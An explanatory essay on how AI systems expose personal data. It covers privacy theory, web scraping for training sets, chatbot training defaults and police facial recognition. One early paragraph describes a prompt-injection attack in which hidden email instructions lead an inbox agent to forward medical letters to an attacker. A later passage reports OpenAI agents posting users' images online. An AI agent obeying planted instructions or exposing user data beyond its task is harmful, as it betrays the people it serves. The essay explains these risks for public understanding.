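# How AI applications expose private information, and the distrust that follows

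## Personal data, surveillance and distrust: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) applications depend on records about people, such as photographs, purchases and private messages. *Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, a definition close to the one in European law. A licence plate is personal data because anyone with access to the register can find the owner, and so is a forum post under a made-up name if a reader could work out who wrote it. *Exposure* happens when personal data reaches a person or organisation that the person it describes did not expect to have it. It can result from a leak, a theft, a sale, a legal order or a deduction from other data.

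The exposure of data can matter even when the data isn't secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* gives the example of medical records, which are private even though many people in a health system see them.

### One person's day

Marta Keller, a fictional 43-year-old bookkeeper, has just learned that she has diabetes. On an ordinary Tuesday, her data passes through, or could pass through, seven steps where it can be exposed: gathering, recognition, joining, inference, memorisation, storage and theft.

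A camera outside the railway station films Marta on her way to work. This is *gathering*, and she can avoid it only by taking another street. At first the footage just shows an unidentified woman in a green coat. It becomes a record about Marta through *recognition*, when software attaches an identity to the image. The software turns her face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often a few hundred, computed so that similar faces get similar lists. It then compares her list with those on a *watchlist*, the set of people or vehicles the operator has told it to look for, and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. Embeddings of text work the same way, so two sentences about insulin get similar lists even if they have no words in common.

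Marta orders glucose test strips through her account with an online chemist. Few people would object to the shop asking for her address and payment details, which it needs for the order. Helen Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, uses a similar purchase to show that doubts begin with what happens to the information after delivery, who else may have it, for how long, and who is responsible if criminals steal it. If the chemist sells its order records to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, the broker could match Marta's email address to a loyalty card and a property register, which is called *joining*.

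Joining records can reveal a fact that no single record contains. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later, another guest says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks knows that this guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals it alone.

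Marta writes on a diabetes forum under a pseudonym. She complains about roadworks on her tram line and mentions that her primary school closed the year she turned nine. She never states her town or her age, but a patient reader could deduce both. Deducing unstated facts from stated ones is called *inference*, and machines can now do it too. A *large language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of what the text describes, so such a model can also answer questions, summarise and reason in words. Anyone can paste Marta's posts into one and ask where the writer probably lives.

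A woman asks an AI assistant, a language model with a chat window, whether she has to tell her employer about a medical diagnosis. The company that runs the assistant keeps the conversation on its servers. This is *storage*, and the company's employees, courts and intruders may be able to access the copy for as long as it exists. If the company also trains its next model on users' chats, that model may retain passages closely enough to reproduce them in response to a stranger's question. Researchers call this *memorisation*. Deleting the chat afterwards does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

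Any of these copies is vulnerable to *theft*. The familiar method is a break-in at the chemist or the AI company. A newer one exploits *AI agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as web search, email or files over many steps. If Marta lets an agent tidy her inbox, an attacker can send her an email with instructions for the agent hidden in it. The agent may then follow them as though Marta had typed them, and forward the clinic's letters to the attacker.

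The steps need not come in this order, and a safeguard at one step may do nothing at another. For example, encrypting the chemist's database can stop a burglar from reading it, but not the chemist from selling the contents.

### Surveillance, profiling and the cost of attention

*Surveillance* is the systematic watching of people or their records in order to identify, judge or influence them. The station camera with its watchlist is an example. *Profiling* is the automated use of a person's data to evaluate or predict something about that person, as when an insurer's program uses Marta's purchase records to raise her premium. The two often occur together, but a bank that scores a loan application from the form alone profiles the applicant without watching her. A thief who steals a database can expose thousands of people without surveillance or profiling.

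Both practices are much older than language models. Nissenbaum recalls that "database matching" caused alarm in the 1980s. The US government could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees to find people who drew a federal salary and also claimed welfare. Congress was worried enough about the practice to pass a law on computer matching in 1988.

Computers could easily compare lists but could not follow a conversation, so listening in on people remained expensive. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who is spying plants a microphone and reports the person's conversations. Phones, payment cards and cheap storage automated surveillance years ago, but spying still needed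 somebody to listen. To hear two hours of talk a day from each of 1,000 people, an agency needs 250 listeners working eight-hour shifts.

Schneier argues that AI removes this limit. A language model can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic, and its owner can run many copies at once. Stored data also lets the watcher choose a target after the data has been collected. An investigator with traffic records can already ask for every red sedan that used a certain road last month. Schneier expects similar searches of recorded speech, such as finding everyone who is planning to attend a protest or checking whether somebody told a suspect what to do.

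His essay, first published in December 2023, argues for a forecast and does not measure how much of this goes on. His point about how cheap the machines are seems convincing to me, but the capacity to listen to everyone does not show that any particular government or company is doing so.

### Precision and recall

Schneier acknowledges that these tools miss things and get things wrong, as people do. Two numbers describe such errors. Suppose software searches ten photographs for Marta, who appears in four of them. It flags five, and three of those show her. *Precision* is the share of claimed matches that are right, here three out of five, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of true matches that the software finds, here three out of four, or 75%.

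An operator can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. Under a stricter setting, the software might flag only one photograph, correctly, which would raise precision to 100% and lower recall to 25%. Low precision harms strangers whom the software mistakes for Marta, while low recall frustrates whoever is looking for her and may benefit Marta herself.

Precision also depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose the police are looking for one person among 10,000 passers-by, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in every 1,000. It will produce about ten false alarms and at most one correct match, a precision of at most about 9%, even though it correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people.

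### Two accounts of privacy

Whether an exposure happened is a question of fact. Whether it wronged Marta depends on what privacy is, and two accounts dominate the discussion.

The older account defines privacy as control over one's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Alan Westin, who in 1967 described privacy as a claim to decide for oneself when, how and how far others learn about one, and to Charles Fried, who in 1968 called it "the control we have over information about ourselves". Fried defended this definition by appealing to friendship, since people show how close they are to others by how much they tell them, and they can do this only if they choose what to tell. The account also explains why being inaccessible is not enough for privacy. Nobody would say that someone who has fallen into a crevasse enjoys privacy, even though no one can reach them. Austin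 objects in *Re-reading Westin* that this definition leaves out much of Westin's view, which described a constant adjustment between the wish to withdraw and the wish to take part in social life.

In commerce, control over personal data now mostly means "notice and choice", in which a company publishes its terms and the customer accepts them or goes elsewhere. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, observes that consumers neither read nor understand these terms, partly because companies make them hard to understand, so companies can in effect do as they like.

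Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a different test for practices such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. Social life divides into settings such as medicine, schooling, commerce and friendship, and each has norms about who may pass what information to whom. A flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. In her later work, she describes each flow by five things: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, or the condition on which the information passes. In her example of a mortgage, the applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of a credit report are the information, and the applicant's signed waiver is the condition.

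On this view, consent is one of many possible conditions under which information may pass. It may also pass in confidence, under legal compulsion, for money, or on the understanding that both sides disclose. Nissenbaum objects that the control account reduces privacy to consent. The station camera differs from people on the pavement because disclosure isn't mutual. Marta could see the people who saw her there, but she cannot see whoever is watching the screen. Defenders of such cameras miss this difference when they say that anyone on the pavement could see her anyway.

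The two accounts differ over the reporting of infectious disease. Suppose Marta catches salmonella at a restaurant, and her doctor reports the case to the public health office although she asks him not to. On the control account, she has lost some privacy, though a defender of that account may well think the safety of other diners justifies the loss. On Nissenbaum's account, an appropriate report does not reduce Marta's privacy at all, so there is nothing to trade off. The report can be appropriate even against her wishes, because preventing contagion is among the purposes of medicine.

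The two views can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Marta ticked a box that lets the chemist sell her order history to "partners", and one partner is a firm that screens job applicants. If consent settles the matter, she has no complaint, but Nissenbaum can still object to the recipient. A control theorist can reasonably reply that nobody controls what they had no real chance to understand, but that reasoning would also invalidate most of the consent that companies now rely on.

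Surveys lend Nissenbaum's account some support, at least as a description of how people react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum in which people's reactions to the sharing of health information varied considerably with the recipient, such as a physician or an advertiser. Judging whether a flow of information is acceptable is harder, because norms can be bad and new technology creates flows that existing norms don't cover. Nissenbaum therefore presumes in favour of the established norm, then asks whose interests the new flow serves, how it affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting.

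Critics doubt that this yields definite answers. James Rule argues that privacy norms are volatile and contested, and Judith DeCew points to the traditional family, whose settled norms may be indefensible. Nissenbaum admits that some practices may have become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes her three questions will expose such cases. Diamantis worries more about how judges would apply the theory. To assess a new technology, a judge must first choose an older setting to compare it with, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, and then weigh purposes and values. Each of these choices is open to argument, and he predicts that over many cases the side with more money and court experience, usually the company, will win the arguments. He does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

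Nissenbaum herself identifies a further gap for AI. Mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare location coordinates mean nothing to most people, so no setting has norms about them, yet companies can infer meaningful facts from them.

### Distrust and untrustworthiness

*Distrust* is a person's expectation that a system, or the organisation behind it, will mishandle the data it receives. A system is *untrustworthy* if it does mishandle data or would do so under foreseeable conditions. Either can exist without the other. If Marta avoids an assistant whose maker reliably deletes every chat within the hour, she distrusts a system that deserves her trust. Her trust is misplaced when she orders without worrying from the chemist that sells her records.

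Such errors are common because customers can seldom see how companies handle their data. According to a 2012 White House report quoted by Nissenbaum, consumers found it difficult to assess "whether a company's privacy practices warrant their trust". She also describes the disbelief of people who discover that widespread tracking is legal. Their trust falls when they find out, although the tracking has not changed. A decline in trust may therefore mean that people have learned about old practices, so it is not enough to show that systems have got worse.

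Using a service does not prove that a person trusts it. Many people say they value their privacy and then post freely about their lives, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several explanations. Martin and Nissenbaum think there may be no paradox, since a person can be happy for friends to read a post without wanting advertisers to have it. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow attribute the behavior to resignation, which they consider a rational response to consumer surveillance.

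Distrust can do damage even when it is mistaken. Nissenbaum notes that patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, however well the clinic guards its files. Schneier makes the related claim that people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves. Marta may not ask her question about her employer because she is unsure who might read it.

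## How AI companies gather personal data for training

Personal data enters AI training sets from two main sources: the public web, and the conversations and files that people give to chatbots. Few companies publish their training sets, but one public collection, DataComp CommonPool, shows in detail how web pages become training data. Machine learning researchers released it in April 2023, and it holds 12.8 billion images with captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) retraces how CommonPool was built and counts some of the personal data still in it.

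### From web page to training set

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. CommonPool's curators used snapshots from 2014 to 2022 made by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. Developers of language models also use Common Crawl, along with pages they scrape themselves, according to *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International. A crawler saves a stolen medical file in the same way as any other page. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl complies, but the request has no legal force. Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after the last of CommonPool's snapshots.

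The curators extracted the addresses of images from each page, along with their *alt text*, the description a website attaches for people who cannot see the picture. They then downloaded 16.8 billion images. Alt text often names whoever is in the picture. One photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed came with the child's full name and medical condition. The download tool also copies hidden tags that cameras write into image files. When Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% of the tags gave a precise latitude and longitude, and about 6% of those images also carried somebody's full name.

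Next, automatic filters discarded sexual and toxic material, but such filters don't catch scanned passports. The curators also removed duplicate entries and any images that overlapped with their planned tests. Removing duplicates normally leaves one copy of each image, and the same picture at two web addresses can still get through. One image of a military document showing a US social security number had been on a social media account in the document holder's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the image out of the dataset.

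The curators knew that the dataset probably contained sensitive data, and their main protection was to blur faces. A detector called SCRFD draws a box around each face it finds, and the download script blurs the area inside. In the curators' own test, SCRFD found about 90.5% of faces, while Amazon's commercial detector found 93.75%. Models trained on blurred images performed about as well as those trained on unblurred ones. However, anyone who downloads the dataset can switch the blurring off and use the list of boxes to locate each detected face.

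Blurring faces does not remove names or numbers, so developers can also use programs that search text for names and for patterns such as card numbers. Hong and colleagues used one, Microsoft's Presidio, and found that it mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers. Such tools also miss details that fit no pattern. Marta's complaint about roadworks on her tram line helps to show where she lives, but it contains no name or number for a filter to catch.

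The last step is *training*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit the data better. That data includes whatever the filters missed. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure that state law requires, OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may include personal information despite its efforts to reduce the amount.

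### The CommonPool audit

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of CommonPool. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The researchers used software to read any text in the remaining images, flagged likely personal details with Presidio and keyword searches, and checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's.

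The researchers counted CVs most carefully. Keyword searches found 3,770 possible CVs, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. Of these, the researchers kept the 168 that they could match to a real person's LinkedIn page, or to a similar source, on at least three details such as middle name, job title and university. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of about 168,000 CVs in the full set, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. Most of the 168 included contact details. Some listed religion, disability or a criminal record, and some gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

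The team ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and looked at the 1,445 in which it found a face but SCRFD did not. Of these, 854 contained real human faces, and the rest were drawings or errors. Those 854 images are 0.85% of the sample, which corresponds to about 109 million images in CommonPool (range 100 to 119 million).

The total for faces is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the missed faces were tiny (under 400 square pixels) and hard to recognise. But some were sharp, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. Both totals are minimums, because the text searches covered mainly English and nobody counted the faces that both detectors missed.

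Companies seldom disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool. The curators meant it for academic research, but its licence permits commercial use. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained partly on its predecessor, LAION-5B, which overlaps with it substantially. Even a model trained on a CV can reproduce it only if it has memorised the text.

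### Users' chats and uploads

Developers have already scraped most of the English-language text they can reach, which gives them a reason to train on what their own customers type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies did not mention the subject. OpenAI described its practices across six documents.

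Anthropic began training on users' chats by default in 2025. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed it as the only one of seven companies that did not train on users' inputs by default. The other six included the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI. In August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of its Claude chatbot could now choose to let the company train on their chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the same change more critically, as a switch to opt-out consent. Previously, Anthropic used chats only if a user turned the setting on, and now it may use them unless the user turns it off. The new policy took effect on October 8, 2025. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users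 leave the setting on and for 30 days if they opt out.

These defaults remained in place in 2026. In March, *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) named the same six companies. In September, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. In July, Google announced that it would also train by default on photos and other material that people upload through its search engine (Axios, *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, 2026). Users can opt out of that as well.

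How easily people can opt out of having their data used for training varies. OpenAI lets users opt out through a switch in ChatGPT's settings or a "do not train on my content" request on its privacy portal, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Temporary chats in ChatGPT are not used for training.

Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training and the saving of chats, so a Gemini user who refuses training also loses the chat history. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), based on Google's help pages as of November 8, found no way to save chats while refusing training. The setting is on by default for adults and covers uploaded files. Even when it is off, a user who sends feedback on an answer also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, which Google may use to improve its models.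 Meta gives American users no simple switch for refusing training, according to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*.

The default is the opposite for business customers, whose chats OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not use for training unless the customer agrees. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. It shows that the companies can run these services without training on the conversations, at least for customers who pay enough or bargain hard enough.

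Companies are less consistent in how they treat teenagers. Under the policies that King and colleagues read, Anthropic barred users under 18, Microsoft did not train on teenagers' chats, and Google trained on them only if the teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not explain whether they treated teenagers' chats differently, so they probably trained on those chats.

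Before training, companies may try to separate a chat from the person who wrote it. Only Microsoft described removing specific items from chats, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI lists disconnecting conversations from the user's account among its privacy measures, but a name typed into the chat can remain. When Marta asks whether she must tell her employer about her diabetes, the employer's name and her job title may identify her without any account number.

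An incident in September 2026 showed that material held for training can leak before it is used to train a model. OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI held the images for training because their owners had not opted out. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) said the same people had "agreed" to the use of their data. Under an opt-out system, both descriptions can apply to someone who has never opened the settings page. The images had passed through a filter meant to prevent them from being traced to their owners. OpenAI has had most of them taken down but has not disclosed what they showed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the filter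 worked.

### The "already public" argument

Developers argue that scraped pages, unlike private chats, were already public because people chose to post the information. On this view, a program that reads a page anyone could read takes nothing hidden, and a person who wanted a smaller audience could have restricted the post to friends. OpenAI states that it uses only information "freely and openly accessible on the internet" and leaves out material behind paywalls. California's privacy law supports part of the argument, since it generally exempts information that people have made public themselves. A strict consent rule would also end collections like CommonPool, because no one could ask permission from everybody shown in 12.8 billion images.

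Critics reply that people posted their material for purposes other than training. Privacy International objects that the writers neither knew of this use nor agreed to it, and could hardly have expected it before 2022. Nissenbaum's theory supports the objection, because Marta wrote her posts on the diabetes forum for other patients, under that forum's norms. Legal scholars add that facts scattered over many little-visited pages have *practical obscurity*, meaning that they are hard to find even though each page is open. A scraper removes that protection by gathering them. If privacy is understood as control, the question is whether Marta gave up control over all later uses when she posted. Few people would think she had if a stranger copied a photograph from her page into an advertisement.

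The CommonPool audit weakens the first step of the developers' argument, because the person described was often not the person who posted. The child photographed in a hospital bed did not publish the picture. Job applicants listed the contact details of their referees, who may never have seen the CV. One site that supplied 0.4% of CommonPool's entries now shows a login screen, though it may have added this after the crawl. The developers' case is much stronger for public figures. Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 entries in their sample that mention celebrities, Donald Trump more than anyone else, and few people would say that training on a news photograph of a president wrongs him by violating his privacy.

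A web crawler cannot distinguish information about a public figure, such as a president, from information about a private person, such as a medical patient. Critics and developers disagree about what a developer should do when it cannot sort the material. The critics have the stronger position, because the developer chose to collect at a scale that makes sorting impossible. Hong and colleagues therefore want the law to limit AI built on indiscriminate scraping. Anyone who believes that the benefits of such models outweigh the harm to the people whose data is collected will reject that conclusion, and an audit cannot settle the disagreement.

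### Why withdrawal is difficult

Someone who wants their data removed from a training set first has to discover that it is there. The site that hosts CommonPool provides a tool for searching the set and requesting removal, but few people would think to look. One person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for the records to be removed. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the data set contained only links.

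Downloaded copies also make personal data hard to remove. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp sets more than two million times, and removing an entry from the public list does not delete it from their computers. Even if the original image disappears from the web, its caption stays on the list.

Personal data is harder to remove from a trained language model than from a database. The online chemist can delete Marta's orders because it stores them as records, but a language model has no such records of her forum posts. During training, each passage slightly changes a great many of the model's internal numbers, and other passages change the same numbers, so no particular number holds her posts. The only sure way to remove their influence is to train the model again without them, which is slow and very expensive for a large model. OpenAI instead lets people ask it to remove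 certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which does not undo the training.

Opting out late may not remove earlier chats from training. OpenAI's switch applies only to new conversations, and Google's help pages do not explain what happens to chats it has already used. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, OpenAI may keep content in its training sets if it separated that content from the user's account before the user asked for deletion. This separation is meant to protect privacy, but it may also prevent the company from identifying whose content to delete.

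Regulators can order a company to delete the model itself. King and colleagues count three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. None of those companies was a major developer of language models.

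## Recognising faces and vehicles in public places

Recognition software identifies people and vehicles by comparing camera footage with photographs or plate numbers already linked to a person. Faces match only to a degree, because no two photographs of the same person are identical. Vehicles are easier to recognise because a number plate is itself an identifier.

### How software matches a face

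Face recognition software first finds each face in the picture, then usually turns it to level the eyes and rescales it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, converts the face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people. The software compares the embedding with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. It then applies a *threshold*, the lowest score that it reports as a match.

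The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a public table of the London force's live facial recognition (LFR) deployments, gives a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment. The scale is specific to the software, and the chance that a match is right also depends on who walks past the cameras, so a score of 0.64 does not mean the match is 64% likely to be right.

A phone that unlocks by face makes a *one-to-one* check against the face it has stored. A camera with a watchlist makes a *one-to-many* search, comparing each passer-by with everyone on the list, and every comparison could produce a false match. If *p* is the chance that two strangers match and *N* is the number of people on the list, the chance of at least one false match for each passer-by is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *pN* when *pN* is small.

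Suppose *p* is one in a billion. Marta, who is on no list, then has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of setting off an alert at a camera with 18,000 people on its watchlist. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. A search of that many faces at the same threshold would have about a 1 in 53 chance of wrongly matching her. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because it treats the comparisons as independent, and some people have far more lookalikes than others.

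British police use one-to-many searches in two main ways. *Live* recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. In *retrospective* recognition, officers search the national database after a crime, using a picture of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media. The software lists the most similar faces and a human operator checks them, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research service.

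NIST (2021), the US standards institute, tests face recognition software in two settings. In "identification", the similarity threshold is above zero, so a search may return no one. In "investigation", the threshold is zero and the software returns the closest faces however poor the resemblance, so a detective gets a list of candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

### Accuracy in tests and on the street

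NIST measures two errors. The *false negative identification rate* is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody anyway. As with precision and recall, lowering one error usually raises the other, so a false negative rate means little unless the false positive rate is fixed.

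The best programs now make very few mistakes with good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a fixed false positive rate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, the largest of which searched a database of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

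Mugshots and visa photographs show a person facing the camera in decent light. On the street, people look down at their phones, turn away, wear hats and walk behind one another, and a camera on a pole films them from above. Police Scotland ran 3,813 pictures from crime scenes and CCTV through the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Only about 2% produced a match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that many of the custody photographs they were compared with were also unusable. Not all of the other 98% were errors, because a search should find nothing when the suspect has no custody photograph.

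Wilding and Boffey report that the software behind the national database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and Black people. Police forces still lobbied to keep using it, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A stricter search does miss some guilty people, but a looser one harms innocent people who resemble a suspect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more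 likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Officers also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

### Why a small error rate can produce many false alerts

Precision falls when a camera searches a large crowd for a few people. In a study of airport boarding, NIST contrasts an airline, which expects nearly every traveller at the gate to be in its database, with a casino looking for compulsive gamblers, which expects nearly every visitor not to be. Police cameras are like the casino's because most of the people they scan are not in the database.

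Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software correctly flags 90% of those 20. That gives 18 true alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often the software wrongly flags one of the other 99,980 people.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
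| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 270,000 | 18 | about 0.4 | 98% |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an officer who stops everyone the software flags will mostly stop innocent people. The rate in the bottom row is roughly what the Metropolitan Police reported for 2026.

### Live recognition in Britain

In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST. The Metropolitan Police publishes figures for each deployment. Between 6 January and 16 October 2026, these total about 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Seventeen alerts were false. The watchlists held about 15,000 to 19,000 people.

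Results varied greatly between streets. On 31 August, cameras on Kensington Park Road in west London scanned about 59,000 faces, which led to 43 alerts and 26 arrests. Cameras near Leicester Square scanned 28,000 faces on 6 August and produced one alert.

Police usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which for the Met in 2026 gives about 0.0004%. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 0.6%, a more useful figure for someone an officer has just stopped. The choice of divisor matters in Australia too. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia claimed an error rate of 0.00065% for a five-month trial, after nine false alerts among 1.38 million scans. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes the calculation. Police arrested none of the nine people, but each had an encounter with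 an officer.

Neither calculation measures recall, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. The Met also counts several dozen alerts as true but "unconfirmed". Even if all of these were wrong, about 98% of its alerts would be right, so the base-rate problem is not a strong objection to the Met's cameras at their present setting. It would become a strong one if the force lowered the threshold to catch more people.

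In the year to September 2025, eight of the Met's ten false facial recognition alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the racial makeup of the crowds scanned. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 times, rising to about once in 18 if half had been. Essex police paused their live facial recognition cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

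### What police gain, and what critics object to

Police argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls. Some alerts lead to useful checks without an arrest. For example, officers may check whether a convicted sex offender is obeying a court ban on certain activities. The Met says in *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* that it finds a breach of such conditions 21% of the time.

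Retrospective searches have also solved serious crimes. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* cites Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. Another official guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, says the technology also helps officers find missing or vulnerable people and identify the dead. In Western Australia's trial, police made 122 arrests and located ten people for a welfare check.

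The evidence that live facial recognition reduces crime is weaker. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, in south London, instead of on a van. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, officers arrested more than 170 people and crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. But that comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of other changes. The Met plans to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

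A trial at London railway stations went much worse. The British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but got one false match and made no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). Perhaps few people on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the cameras missed them, but the alert figures don't show which.

Critics object that the cameras check everybody in order to find a few people, whereas an officer normally needs a reason to check a person's identity. Better software would not answer this objection. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, calls the station cameras a "digital police line-up" in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Police in London and Western Australia reply that they delete the images of people who do not match. This limits what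 officers can later learn about where Marta went, but she still cannot walk down the street without being checked.

Some British shops also compare customers' faces with lists of suspected shoplifters. A person can be put on such a list without being arrested or convicted. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute for police use, a new oversight body and more consistent rules between police and private companies.

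### Clearview AI and searches of the open web

Clearview AI, an American company, set out to identify almost anyone, whereas a police watchlist can identify only the people on it. The company copied photographs from websites and social media, often against the sites' rules, according to The Verge Today's *Clearview ai ice contract privacy immigration*. In early 2020 it had about 3 billion images. It now advertises more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

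An investigator uploads a picture of a face, and Clearview's software returns similar faces from its collection. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* describes the same process at US Customs and Border Protection. The page a picture came from often includes a name, an employer or a list of friends. People can be identified this way even if they have never posted anything themselves, for example from a colleague's office party photograph that names them in the caption.

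Searching such a large collection turns up more lookalikes. In the earlier example, one in a billion comparisons between strangers produced a false match. At that rate, a search of 70 billion images would return about 70 false matches on average. Clearview can reduce that number with a stricter threshold, but an investigator with one blurred picture has a reason to want a looser one.

Clearview AI's customers are mainly government agencies. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* records a $9.2 million contract in September 2025 with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* cites procurement records that list investigating assaults on ICE officers as one purpose. Clearview's then chief executive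 said in 2020 that its software had helped ICE investigators rescue children from sexual abuse. European regulators have fined the company, and EU law now forbids building face databases by untargeted scraping.

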